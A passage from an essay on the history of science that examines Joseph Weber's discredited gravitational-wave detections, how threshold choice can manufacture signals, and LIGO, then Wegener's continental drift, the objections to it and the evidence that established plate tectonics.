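Theorists took the announcement seriously and tried to work out what could be producing the waves. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts Weber's rate of detection at about a thousand times what physicists expected from calculations based on general relativity. In a 1972 review of the field, William Press and Kip Thorne found that each burst looked reasonable on its own, about what a strong supernova in the galaxy would produce, but there were far too many bursts.

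Weber estimated that if the source was at the galactic centre and sent out waves equally in all directions, it was converting about 1,000 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves every year. The physicists Dennis Sciama, George Field and Martin Rees calculated that a continuous loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have had visible effects elsewhere in the galaxy, but astronomers saw none. Weber had suggested that the source was the ten billion solar masses at the centre of the galaxy, but at 1,000 a year that mass would last only ten million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

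Some astronomical evidence seemed to support Weber. Sciama (1969), in *Is the Galaxy losing Mass on a Time Scale of a Billion Years?*, reasoned that if the galaxy had been losing mass at Weber's rate for over a billion years, no star could still be in an orbit that takes longer than a billion years. He found that the longest orbits did seem to take about that long, but warned that there might be other reasons for this.

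The objection from mass loss was not conclusive, because the source might have been much closer than the galactic centre, have switched on recently, or have sent its waves out in a narrow beam that happened to point at us. But a nearby source would not explain why the coincidences peaked when the bars faced the galactic centre. That peak was Weber's best evidence that the events came from space, but it also made them hardest to believe, because it suggested a distant source. A physicist in 1970 could reasonably have thought that Weber was very probably wrong and that somebody should check his results.

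### Searches that found nothing

Many people did check. Within a year of the announcement at least ten groups were building detectors or proposing to, and Franklin counts six experiments that failed to find Weber's waves by the time physicists reached a consensus in about 1975. Logan, Bartusiak and Franklin describe the main ones, along with a longer search some years later:

| Group | Detector | Length of run | Result |
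|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | Two bars very like Weber's | 20 days by early 1973 | About 30 near-coincidences, with pulses of very different shapes in the two bars |
| Bell Laboratories | One bar of 3.6 tonnes, ringing at 710 vibrations a second | Six weeks from December 1972 | No jump larger than half the thermal motion |
| Glasgow | Two bars, each a third the mass of Weber's | Seven months | No signal |
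| IBM | One bar of 118 kilograms | A month in 1973 | One pulse, probably noise |
| Munich and Frascati | Two bars closely copied from Weber's | 150 days between July 1973 and May 1974 | No signal |
| Bell Laboratories and Rochester | Two large bars | 440 days, 1979 to 1981 | One event, apparently from a local cause |

Weber replied in January 1973 that nobody had repeated his experiment with similar or better equipment. This was a fair point at the time, because the other groups had used smaller bars, noisier electronics or different methods of analysis, and several had only one detector. Logan agreed that a definitive comparison would probably need two detectors running together. The Munich and Frascati groups then made that comparison, using bars of the same design as Weber's, down to the crystals around the waist, which Weber had insisted were essential. They recorded no events in 150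 days, although Weber was reporting at least one a day.

### Making a signal out of noise

Meanwhile David Douglass of the University of Rochester, who was running a bar detector in collaboration with Weber, found an error in Weber's computer program that made it register coincidences where none had occurred. Over one five-day period, nearly all the coincidences Weber had counted as real came from this error.

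A second mistake was worse. Weber had reported coincidences between his detector in Maryland and Douglass's in Rochester, but one laboratory kept its records in local time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, and he had lined them up wrongly. The data that seemed to coincide were four hours apart, far longer than a gravitational wave takes to travel between the two detectors, so they could not contain a common signal. His method could therefore produce an excess of coincidences whether or not there were waves.

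Weber's critics mainly suspected that he was choosing his thresholds after seeing the data. A threshold is the size a pulse must reach before it counts. If it is too low, accidental coincidences swamp the real ones, and if it is too high, the real ones disappear too. No value is obviously correct, so even an honest scientist can be tempted to try several and keep the one that works best, and can find a signal in pure noise that way.

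Suppose that two bars are detecting only noise. They produce an average of 100 accidental coincidences a week with a low threshold and 25 with a high one. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so these will vary by about 10 and 5. In the first week there are 94 coincidences at the low threshold, six below average, and 29 at the high threshold, four above. The analyst concludes that the high threshold has cut out noise and revealed the signal, so he uses that one. In the second week there are 108 at the low threshold, eight above average, and 23 at the high one, two below. This time he decides that a high threshold would miss the weaker waves, so he uses the low one.

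Each decision sounds sensible. If he had fixed either threshold in advance, his weekly excess would average zero. By taking whichever looks better each week, he gets an excess that averages about 0.4 times the typical random variation, which is too small to notice in a single week. Over a year, the excesses add up to 52 × 0.4, or about 21 times the weekly variation, while the random variation in the total grows only to the square root of 52, or about 7.2 times. The year's total excess is therefore about 2.9 times its random variation. If he had not been choosing, an excess that large would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. It appears only when there is no delay between the two records, because he was looking at those counts when he chose, so the plot of coincidences against delay peaks exactly where a real signal would put it.

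The effect builds up much faster with more options. If Weber had five methods of analysis that gave unrelated results, ten weeks would be enough to produce an excess of about 3.7 times the random variation. Richard Garwin and James Levine, who had built the IBM detector, produced a false signal of this kind in a computer simulation, and Peter Kafka of the Munich group did the same with real data.

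Weber denied that he had done this, and his critics could not prove it. But the American Physical Society's history notes that he did not define his thresholds consistently or precisely. Trimble, an astronomer who was married to Weber for 28 years, recalls in her memoir *Wired by Weber* (2017) that he, his secretary and at one stage she herself examined the paper charts by eye, with thresholds that changed over the years. Saulson, a physicist who worked on LIGO, reports in his talk *Joe Weber and the “original sin” of gravitational wave detection* (2014) that Weber often said a search for gravitational waves should be judged mainly by whether it produced signals. A scientist who believes this will keep adjusting his methods until he finds signals, and he can do so in good faith.

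At an MIT conference in June 1974, Garwin publicly confronted Weber with the errors. The two men approached each other with clenched fists, and the moderator raised his cane to keep them apart.

### What counts as a working detector?

If Weber's events had arrived at random, averaging one a day, the chance that two good detectors would record none in 150 days would have been about 1 in 10⁶⁵. But the strength of the null result is limited by our confidence that the Munich and Frascati detectors worked, and the chance that they had some fault nobody noticed is vastly greater than 1 in 10⁶⁵.

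Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who followed the field for decades, used Weber's case to argue that experiments alone cannot settle this. We need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. But we judge whether a detector is good by checking that it gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. We can test a thermometer in boiling water, but nobody in 1973 could produce a gravitational wave strong enough to test a bar.

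Weber's supporters could therefore blame every null result on a bad detector. Some did, pointing out that he had spent a dozen years perfecting his equipment while some of his rivals had spent less than a year. Weber said he would not believe anything until others had reproduced the experiment that was "known to work".

As a substitute for the boiling water, the critics gave their bars small pushes of known energy, usually with an electric field, and checked that the pulses showed up in the data. Collins objects that such a push is not a gravitational wave. The test assumes that a wave would affect the bar in the same way, and Weber's supporters were free to reject that assumption.

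Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science who has debated Collins in print since 1994, thinks that the critics had good independent reasons to trust their results. They could detect their calibration pulses. When they analysed their data by Weber's preferred method, they could not detect the pulses, and neither could Weber. The groups also exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They tried Weber's method on their own data in case their usual method was hiding the waves, and found no waves.

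Franklin's argument is stronger. Collins is right that calibration depends on an assumption, but Weber relied on the same one. The only reason to expect an aluminium bar to respond to a gravitational wave is the theory that the wave acts on it like a force on a spring, and if that theory is right, a push of known energy is a good substitute for a wave. Weber did suggest in 1970 that his bars might contain stored energy that a wave could release, as a small noise can start an avalanche, which would make them far more sensitive than the theory implied. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this. For two months they gave their bar pushes too weak to detect, to see whether stored energy would amplify them, and it did not. They also gave it five equal pushes in quick succession. The first should have used up any stored energy and so produced the largest response, but all five responses were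 the same size.

The regress also doesn't explain the coincidences Weber found between signals recorded four hours apart. His supporters could blame null results on other people's detectors, but the four-hour error was in his own analysis.

Collins has a point about individual experiments. Each had some gap that a determined believer could use to dismiss its result. Drever admitted this in Tel Aviv in 1974, when the main experimenters met to compare results. His own detector might have missed long pulses, while the Bell and Munich detectors were best at finding the kind of wave that theorists expected. But the gaps were in different places, so he thought the experiments together closed most of them. Even then, he said only that Weber was probably wrong.

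### Weber's defence

Weber never accepted this. He had stopped taking a direct part in the data analysis in 1972 so that nobody could accuse him of bias, and his group inserted artificial pulses to check that the programmers would find them. These precautions were useful, but they would not prevent somebody from choosing a threshold after seeing its effect. Saulson judges that Weber never carried out a blind analysis, in which scientists fix all their choices before they see the result.

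Weber's best reply came in 1976, when he and his colleagues published data from December 1973 at a range of thresholds, from one that admitted about 10,000 accidental coincidences to one that admitted about 60. The excess was 2.1 times the random variation at the lowest threshold and about 3 to 4 times at most of the others. This is good evidence that the excess in those data did not depend on one lucky choice of threshold. It is weaker evidence for gravitational waves, because every figure came from the same nine days of data, and an accidental excess of large pulses would show up at many thresholds.

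In the same paper, Weber tried to explain why the method that worked best on calibration pulses found almost nothing in his data. He argued that one strong wave would make his bar cross the threshold several times as the ringing died away, so his own method would count it several times. Levine pointed out that the method would also count noise several times. Nobody published a reply to the paper. Franklin remarks that the only real test might have been for Weber to let another physicist reanalyse his data.

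In 1984 Weber wrote that others had confirmed all his observations, citing a joint result with a group in Rome and one from Stanford. The Rome group had run its bar at the same time as one of his in July 1978, and the two teams reported an excess of coincidences about 3.6 times the random variation. But the excess came almost entirely from the first three of the eight days, and his Rome colleagues would describe it only as a background. The Stanford group had not claimed to detect any waves and had used its data to put an upper limit on them.

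By then Weber had a new theory in which quantum effects made his bars enormously more sensitive to gravitational waves, and he had extended it to neutrinos. When light from an exploding star reached Earth in February 1987, the Maryland and Rome bars were the only ones running. Weber reported that they had picked up gravitational waves from the star, but the pulses coincided with a few disputed neutrino detections, about five hours before the ones everyone accepted. In 1996 he reported that pulses in his bars had coincided with bursts of gamma rays from space.

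The National Science Foundation had cut his funding to $50,000 a year in 1975, and in some later years it gave him nothing. Weber kept the two largest bars running anyway. Trimble writes that the bars were getting noisier because the cement holding the crystals in place had aged and cracked. They were still recording when he died on 30 September 2000, and the last data tape ran out a day or two later.

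No one has established what caused Weber's signals. Physicists have proposed many technical explanations, but Saulson says none has gained lasting acceptance. Tyson found a weak correlation between the signals and changes in the Earth's magnetic field, but Weber had exposed his bars to much stronger fields without any response. Darrell Gretz, the technician who worked with Weber for decades, still thought in 2016 that the bars had been responding to something real.

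### What LIGO detected

Physicists had disagreed about whether gravitational waves exist. Einstein changed his mind more than once, and some relativists doubted that the waves could carry energy. By 1959 nearly everyone at a major conference on the subject accepted that they could. Weber and the Princeton physicist John Wheeler had helped make the theoretical case in a 1957 paper.

The first strong observational evidence for gravitational waves came from radio astronomy rather than bars. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a spinning neutron star that emits regular radio pulses, in orbit around another neutron star. Over the following years Taylor and his colleagues timed the pulses and found that the orbit was shrinking at the rate general relativity predicts for two stars losing energy to gravitational waves. The agreement was eventually within one per cent. This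 showed that the waves exist, but nobody had yet detected one arriving on Earth.

LIGO's two observatories, in Louisiana and Washington State, detected a gravitational wave on 14 September 2015. Each observatory compares the lengths of two arms four kilometres long by bouncing lasers between mirrors. The wave came from two black holes that had merged about 1.3 billion light years away, converting about three solar masses into gravitational waves. Its strain peaked at about 10⁻²¹.

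Weber's reported events were about as large as his bars' thermal motion, a strain of around 10⁻¹⁶. LIGO measured a strain 100,000 times smaller, and since a wave's energy depends on the square of its strain, Weber's events would have carried ten billion times the energy. Sejnowski hoped in 1974 that better bars would reach 10⁻²⁰ within a decade, which would still not have been enough to detect LIGO's wave. The wave's frequency was also too low, rising from about 35 to 250 vibrations a second when a bar like Weber's needs 1,660. Even if the two black holes had merged at the centre of our galaxy, about 50,000 times closer, the wave would have had a smaller strain than Weber reported and too low a frequency to ring his bars. Weber's estimate of 1,000 solar masses radiated a year would require more than 300 such mergers a year in our galaxy.

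LIGO did not vindicate Weber's 1969 announcement, because it gave no support to his events and confirmed a prediction that his critics shared. There is a better case that it vindicated his claim that physicists could detect the waves, which few others believed at the time. Sejnowski reports that in the 1960s nearly all workers in the field considered detection "exceedingly unlikely", and Trimble remembers Weber, her husband, quoting the physicist Peter Bergmann as saying that nothing would come of his work for a hundred years. Weber was right that detection was possible and the majority were too pessimistic, though success took more than half a century and a different kind of instrument.

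Several physicists who rejected Weber's data have credited him with starting the search for gravitational waves. Tyson, whose experiments at Bell Laboratories did much to discredit the events, said that Weber's downfall was knowing little about data analysis, but that he deserved credit for drawing others into the field. Inside Science's *The Man Who Might Have Won a Nobel Prize* (2017) reports that Thorne, one of LIGO's founders, called Weber the founding father of the field, and that Douglass thought Weber would have shared the 2017 Nobel Prize for LIGO if he had lived. In APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2020), Wheeler says that nobody else had the courage to look until Weber showed that it was possible.

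These tributes are good evidence of Weber's influence, particularly when they come from people who had spent years proving him wrong, but they are not evidence that the events he reported were real, and the physicists who offered them did not claim otherwise. His influence varied from person to person. Drever visited Weber's laboratory in 1970, started his own programme and later helped to found LIGO. Rainer Weiss, who did more than anyone to develop LIGO's laser design, told an interviewer that he came to doubt both Weber's result and Weber's idea of how the detector worked. Inside Science says only that Weber "perhaps" inspired the experiments that followed.

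The most generous verdict comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, in the Institute for Advanced Study essay *Unfashionable Pursuits, Leaps in the Dark, and Detecting Gravitational Waves*. He says that Weber was right to build the first detectors and wrong to claim that they had detected anything, which is fair. He also credits Weber with one of the two ideas behind the discovery, that a mechanical device could turn a distortion of space into a signal. This is a little too kind, because Saulson traces the idea to a 1957 talk by the physicist Felix Pirani, which Weber heard, and credits Weber with turning a thought experiment into a working apparatus. Dyson was not a neutral judge, since he had encouraged Weber from the beginning and the Institute had supported Weber on three visits.

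Weber's methods lasted better than his results. Like Weber, LIGO looks for coincidences between distant detectors and shifts one record in time against the other to estimate how many are accidental. Physicists also learned from his mistakes. Other groups had been able to check Weber's claims, but Saulson argued in 2014, a year before the detection, that no second network of laser detectors could check a claim by the first. He therefore urged his colleagues to do documented blind analyses and share their data.

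## Was Wegener's evidence wrong, or only his mechanism?

Most of Wegener's observations have held up, unlike Weber's signals, which other physicists looked for and did not find. Geologists explain many of those observations as Wegener did. But the two forces he proposed could not have moved a continent, and he relied on measurements of Greenland's movement that were wrong by a factor of several hundred.

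Around the end of 1910, while looking through a colleague's new atlas, Wegener noticed that the east coast of South America seemed to fit the west coast of Africa. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea back to the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that America had been torn away from Europe and Africa. Wegener's contribution was to assemble a large body of evidence from fossils, rocks and ancient climates, and to argue that moving continents explained all of it.

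### Fossils, floating rock and ice

In the autumn of 1911 Wegener came across a book by a German schoolteacher, Theodor Arldt. According to the Geological Society's *100 years of mobilism*, Arldt had compiled the views of some twenty palaeontologists on the species of lands now on opposite sides of an ocean. The species of Brazil and Africa began to diverge late in the Early Cretaceous, a little over 100 million years ago. Before that, animals and plants had somehow crossed between the two.

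Geologists usually explained this by land bridges that had since sunk into the sea. Wegener thought that was physically impossible. Gravity measurements had shown that continents float on denser rock, much as ice floats on water, a principle called isostasy. Scandinavia, for example, is still slowly rising because the weight of its ice sheets is gone. A continent-sized piece of light rock therefore cannot sink to the ocean floor. If the species needed a land connection and it could not have sunk, the continents must have moved apart.

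This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as the list of alternatives. In the early 1930s two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed another alternative, that mountain-building had raised narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, and that these had later subsided. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls this plainly ad hoc, since the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the idea was popular in North America.

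But an isthmus cannot explain the traces of ancient glaciers. Roughly 300 million years ago, glaciers left scratched bedrock and heaps of rubble in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If these lands were then where they are now, ice covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached across the equator into India, yet geologists had found no confirmed trace of it anywhere else in the north. When Wegener put the continents back together, all the ice fitted into an area no larger than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages had covered, centred on a South Pole near the southern tip of Africa. There was no good reason to expect this pattern if the continents were fixed, so the likelihood ratio strongly favoured drift.

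One exception was a supposed glacial deposit of the same age near Boston, which Wegener's map placed almost on the equator. In a 1924 book, he and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, questioned whether the deposit was really glacial or that old. This could have been an excuse, but geologists have since redated the deposit to more than 200 million years earlier. The coal beds also agreed with the map. Fossil trees from near Wegener's equator had no annual rings, as expected where there are no seasons, while trees from his middle latitudes had them.

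The American palaeobotanist Edward Berry accused Wegener of a "selective search through the literature" for support. This was a fair worry, because such a search can turn up impressive matches for a false theory too. The best answer came from Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist. He travelled to South America in 1923 to check whether its rocks matched Africa's, after Reginald Daly of Harvard persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington to pay for the trip. Du Toit already favoured drift, so he was not a neutral judge, but he could not choose which rocks would be there. In 1927 he published a detailed comparison that strongly supported Wegener.

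### Two forces that were too weak

Wegener spent little time on the causes of continental drift, and in 1912 he wrote that it was too early to look for them, but he still suggested two forces. The first comes from the Earth's rotation, which makes the planet bulge at the equator. A floating continent's centre of gravity is slightly higher than that of the rock it displaces. Because of the bulge, gravity and buoyancy do not quite line up at these two heights, and the difference pushes the continent gently towards the equator. The second force comes from the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation and might drag the continents westward.

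We estimate that the push towards the equator on a continent 35 kilometres thick at a latitude of 45 degrees is about two millionths of the continent's weight. If the continent is 5,000 kilometres long and nothing underneath holds it back, the push produces a pressure of about three atmospheres at the front edge. Wegener needed that edge to crumple into mountains, but supporting a plateau five kilometres high takes about 1,300 atmospheres, so the force is too weak by a factor of about 400.

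The tides lengthen the day by only about two thousandths of a second per century, which implies that their drag on the Earth's surface is around a hundred million times weaker than the push towards the equator. A tidal drag strong enough to raise mountains would stop the Earth turning within a year.

Wegener's supporters could correctly reply that rock may resist a sudden blow and still flow under a slow, steady push, as glacier ice does. Scandinavia's rise shows this. If the rock beneath the continents has no minimum strength, even a tiny force will eventually move them, but it still has to move them fast enough. Given the stiffness that geophysicists infer from Scandinavia's rise, the push towards the equator would move a continent by roughly a tenth of a millimetre a year, which is hundreds of times too slow.

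Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, insisted that the Earth's crust was too rigid for continents to drift. The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift*, written by a geophysicist, reports that he still thought so when he died in 1989. He was wrong about drift, but he was right that the forces Wegener proposed could not cause it.

A stronger force would not have solved a further problem with Wegener's mechanism. He thought that the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, and *On the origin of continents*, in Works in Progress, compares them to icebreakers in a frozen sea. A mistake about melting points had misled him. His 1912 paper and the first two editions of his book said that continental rock had a melting point 200 to 300 degrees higher than the rock beneath it, so the continents could be solid while the material around them was still fluid. Most continental rocks in fact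 melt at a lower temperature than the rock beneath them. He dropped the claim from the third edition but still had the continents moving through the floor. The Austrian geologist Franz Kossmat objected that the floor was too firm for this, and other critics pointed out that a continent strong enough to plough through it would hardly be weak enough to crumple into mountains.

In 1912 Wegener had come close to a better answer. He suggested that the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, the chain of underwater mountains down the middle of the Atlantic, might be where the ocean floor keeps tearing open and hot material rises to fill the gap. He later abandoned the idea.

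### Greenland

Wegener hoped to prove continental drift by measuring it directly. Expeditions had measured the longitude of places in north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907, and the later figures put Greenland further west. He took this as evidence that Greenland was moving many metres a year. The 1934 newspaper article *Wegener Theory* reported that a Norwegian expedition using wireless time signals had found an apparent shift of 615 metres since 1870, about ten metres a year, and said that this proved the case.

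Finding longitude requires knowing the time at a distant reference point. The older expeditions had no wireless, so they had worked out that time from the position of the Moon. The Moon moves slowly against the stars, so a tiny error in its position becomes a large error in time. At that latitude, 615 metres corresponds to only about five seconds of time, an error that misjudging the Moon's position by less than a five-hundredth of its width would produce. Salomon Calvi (1931), in *Epeirophorese*, a book on continental movement, printed a letter from the geodesist Kohlschütter warning that nothing final could yet be concluded from these longitudes.

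The Danish Geodetic Survey tested this properly by measuring the longitude of one pillar on Greenland's west coast in 1927 and again in 1936. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) quotes the Survey's director, Niels Nørlund, as saying that the two results were practically the same. A drift of ten metres a year would have moved the pillar 90 metres. Nørlund concluded that Wegener had overrated the accuracy of the old observations.

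Greenland is moving away from Europe at about two centimetres a year, or about 18 centimetres in nine years, which was too little for any instrument of the time to detect. The Danish result therefore refuted Wegener's estimate of the speed but was not evidence against drift at the true speed.

Wegener's overestimate of Greenland's speed agreed with another of his mistakes. Mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses had lived in central Europe during the recent ice ages, and he inferred that the climate had been too dry for an ocean to lie nearby. He therefore concluded that Greenland had separated from Europe within the last couple of million years, when it actually separated over 50 million years ago. Such a recent separation required movement of metres a year, so the faulty longitude measurements seemed to confirm it.

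### What the critics said in New York

In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. According to Cottier's Discover magazine article *Continental Drift*, speakers attacked every line of Wegener's evidence, and many of their criticisms were valid, particularly those of the two forces he had proposed.

Other objections to Wegener were weak. Schuchert slid clay cut-outs of the continents over a globe to show that they did not fit together. The British geophysicist Edward Bullard, who later fitted them with a computer, said that Schuchert's illustrations were so bad that it was hard to see how he had got such a false result. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago quoted a colleague as saying that believing Wegener would mean forgetting "everything which has been learned in the last 70 years". If true, this would have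 been a good reason to give moving continents a low prior, but geologists who later accepted them kept most of what they had learned.

*American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the common view among historians that the symposium was when American geologists turned against drift, pointing out that they had already debated it extensively. It also denies that the symposium papers justified rejecting every form of drift. That seems right, because the best objections applied to particular details of Wegener's version. The same is true of a later objection. In 1943 the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson used fossil mammals to test whether continents had been joined, but the mammals he relied on lived after the Atlantic had opened, so his test could count only against the late dates Wegener gave for the continents' separation.

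| Objection | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Rotation and tides are too weak to move continents | Sound |
| Continents cannot plough through a solid ocean floor | Sound, but irrelevant if the floor moves too |
| The Greenland longitudes are unreliable | Sound |
| Wegener chose the evidence that suited him | Partly sound, though du Toit's fieldwork answered much of it |
| The coasts of Africa and South America do not really fit | Wrong |
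| Narrow land bridges can explain the matching fossils | Possible for some of the fossils, but no help with the ice |
| Fossil mammals show that the continents were separate | Sound only against Wegener's dates |

### Was the missing mechanism the reason?

The usual story is that geologists rejected continental drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. The broadcaster David Attenborough recalled asking a university lecturer in the late 1940s why he did not discuss drift. The lecturer sneered that Attenborough should first prove there was a force that could move continents.

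Oreskes says this explanation is false, because geologists debated possible mechanisms at length. Daly suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly proposed that heat from radioactive elements periodically melts the rock beneath the continents, allowing weak forces to move them for a while. Frankel's *The continental drift controversy* (2012) devotes a chapter to the dispute about mechanisms, which he dates from 1921 to 1951.

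The British geologist Arthur Holmes made the most important proposal in the late 1920s. He argued that radioactive heat makes the solid but slowly flowing rock of the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, circulate like soup in a heated pan. Currents rise under the mid-ocean ridges, where continents have split, then spread sideways, carrying the continents along, and sink at the deep ocean trenches. Oreskes reports that many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause of drift, but opposition in the United States continued.

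This shows that geologists had candidates for a mechanism, but not that they had good evidence for any of them. Holmes could not observe the currents, and a sceptic in 1931 could reasonably say that he had made up a process to suit the conclusion. A better argument against the usual story is that geologists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s as a description of how the plates move, without agreeing on the forces that move them. Geophysicists still argue about those forces. If the lack of a known cause had been enough to reject drift, it should have been enough to reject plate tectonics too.

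But "lack of a mechanism" could mean either that nobody knew what pushes the continents or that nobody could explain how a continent gets through thousands of kilometres of solid rock. The first is a modest problem, since people knew that ice ages had happened long before they knew why. The second is a reason to think that drift as Wegener described it was impossible. Plate tectonics removed this second problem by having the ocean floor move with the continents. Holmes had already done much the same, so the objection was good in 1926 but became much weaker once critics could read his work.

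In explaining why drift was rejected, Oreskes emphasises the commitments of American geologists more than the missing mechanism. Many believed that a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses at once and stay close to the observations, so Wegener, who started with a theory and then collected evidence for it, looked to them like a bad scientist. They also relied on using the present to interpret the past, and they worried that drift would undermine this, because a continent now near the equator would no longer be a reliable guide to tropical life in the past.

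Her other reason is that drift seemed to contradict an assumption American surveyors had used to predict variations in gravity across the United States with great precision. A mountain can float high either because its rock is less dense than the surrounding rock or because its crust is thicker. The surveyors had assumed that the rock was less dense, whereas drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places. But the success of their predictions was weaker evidence for the assumption than it looked, since both accounts predict less mass beneath mountains.

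These commitments help explain why Americans were more hostile than Europeans, but they cannot fully explain the hostility. Jeffreys was British, and so was Philip Lake, who accused Wegener of "advocating a cause" instead of seeking the truth. Some writers blame prejudice against Wegener as an outsider and a German. But the physicist Trefil points out that he was a leading member of the German scientific establishment, and Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, adds that Nature gave him a full-page obituary praising his work in geophysics. By the late 1920s geologists associated drift as much with Joly and Holmes as with him.

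### The evidence that changed minds

In the 1950s, British physicists studying the magnetism of old rocks reopened the question. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and preserve that direction. The field is level at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole, and in between its angle of dip depends on latitude:

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

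Lava that formed at 30 degrees north has a dip of about 49 degrees. If we find it today at 60 degrees north, where the dip should be 74 degrees, either the continent or the pole has moved.

To tell whether the pole or the continents had moved, researchers used rocks of different ages to trace the pole's apparent position over time. If only the pole had moved, every continent should give the same path. By the late 1950s, results from India and Australia in particular showed that the paths differed, so the continents had moved relative to one another. These data did not depend on fossils or glaciers, so geologists' doubts about Wegener's sources did not apply to them.

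The evidence from the ocean floor was even stronger. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea of mantle currents and proposed that new floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges and spreads out on both sides. Other researchers had found that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses direction. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, realised that they could use these reversals to test Hess's idea. Rock that forms at a ridge is magnetised in the direction of the field at the time. As the floor spreads, it should form parallel stripes of alternately normal and reversed magnetism, with the same pattern on both sides of the ridge.

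For example, the field last reversed about 780,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 2 centimetres a year on each side, the boundary marking this reversal should now be about 16 kilometres from the ridge on both sides. Earlier reversals should appear further out, in the order that geologists know from lavas on land. By 1966, researchers had confirmed the prediction with magnetic surveys that the US Navy had largely paid for. It is hard to think of another reason why the magnetic pattern on one side of a ridge should mirror the pattern on the other.

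Earthquakes provided another test. Long cracks cut across the ridges, and the ridge sections on either side don't line up. Suppose you stand at a crack and the ridge on the far side continues to your right. If the crack had simply broken a straight ridge, the far side must have slid to the right. But the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson argued in 1965 that the ridge sections had always been out of line and that new floor was spreading from each of them. In that case, the floor on the far side should be moving left between the two sections. Earthquakes should occur only on that stretch of the crack, because beyond it both sides move the same way. Wilson called these cracks transform faults. In 1967 the American seismologist Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to check the direction of movement and found that it matched Wilson's prediction.

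Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker, in California, and Jason Morgan, at Princeton, then described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates rotating on a sphere. In April 1968 Scientific American published *The Confirmation of Continental Drift* by the geologist Patrick Hurley (1968).

Not everyone thinks the evidence was decisive. Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, denies that geologists changed their minds because they had more facts. He is right about the fossils and the ice, which had been available since 1912, but the magnetic stripes were new. Pellegrini argues that evidence alone never changes how people think. He cites a survey in which 22% of American geologists accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% by 1977, and he notes that many recent converts knew as little of the new research as the remaining opponents did. Many of these converts presumably trusted their colleagues.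 But the geologists in the survey who knew the modern evidence best had accepted drift before 1970, as we would expect if the evidence had persuaded those who read it.

### What plate tectonics kept

Geologists kept Wegener's conclusion that the continents were once a single landmass, which he called Pangaea, and that they broke apart and are still moving. They also kept his explanations of the southern ice and the matching rocks and fossils. They discarded his two forces, his idea that continents plough through the ocean floor, his rate of movement and many of his dates. In the modern theory, the moving pieces are plates about 100 kilometres thick that include ocean floor as well as continent, and they travel at a few centimetres a year.

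Holmes was not completely right either, because he thought mantle currents dragged the continents along like a conveyor belt. *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (Krill, 2011) gives the modern account, in which the old, cold ocean floor sinks into the mantle at the trenches and its weight supplies most of the force that moves the plate, by pulling the rest of it along.

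### Longwell's verdict

Chester Longwell, a Yale geologist who had doubted drift for four decades, is often quoted as dismissing its early supporters even after drift was accepted. The Mountain Mystery dates the remark to 1968 and has Longwell saying that they "based most of their case on the wrong reasons" and could not visualise a mechanism. Krill traces it to a 1969 textbook by Longwell and two co-authors, and attributes it to Longwell because of its style. In the textbook, the sentence ends with the more careful claim that the early supporters could not visualise a mechanism "consistent with other evidence".

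The complaint about wrong reasons is unfair. The same passage lists the matching coastlines and the similar rocks of India, Australia, South Africa and South America, which were good reasons in 1969 and still are. The arguments that failed were about how the continents moved and how fast. The complaint about the mechanism is fair to Wegener's two forces but not to Holmes, whom the passage does not mention. Krill replies that Holmes's mechanism was perfectly consistent with the evidence, which is nearly true, although nobody could confirm the mechanism at the time.

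Krill also shows that Longwell had once been much more sympathetic. In 1926 Longwell told Schuchert privately that Joly and Holmes together had "a beautiful theory" that he expected to be epoch-making, but his published review was lukewarm. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Chester R. Longwell*, he is unconvinced but says drift deserves "respectful and sympathetic interest". Krill accuses him of later hiding evidence, because the 1962 edition of his textbook replaced a clear map of earthquakes along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge with a much cruder one. The change is suspicious, but we cannot tell from the maps alone why he made it.

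### Correcting the mistakes

We can compare Prout, Weber and Wegener by correcting their mistakes and seeing how much evidence is left. If we replace Prout's adjusted densities with the measured ones, most of his whole numbers disappear. If we remove the computer error and the four-hour mismatch from Weber's results and fix his thresholds in advance, we have no good reason to think his bars detected anything. If we remove the forces, the longitudes and the late dates from Wegener's book, we still have the ice, the fossils, the matching rocks and the argument that continents cannot sink. He could not say what moved the continents and was badly wrong about their speed, but neither the mechanism nor the speed was among his main reasons for thinking they had moved.

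## How far should a failed argument lower belief in its conclusion?

After removing the mistakes from a dissenter's case, we still have to decide how far to lower our credence in his conclusion. Some failures should only return it to where it stood before we heard the argument, and others should push it much lower. The numbers below are illustrations. Some are philosophers' estimates of what past scientists believed, but these are also guesses, since no one recorded how confident the chemists of 1815 were.

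### Taking evidence back

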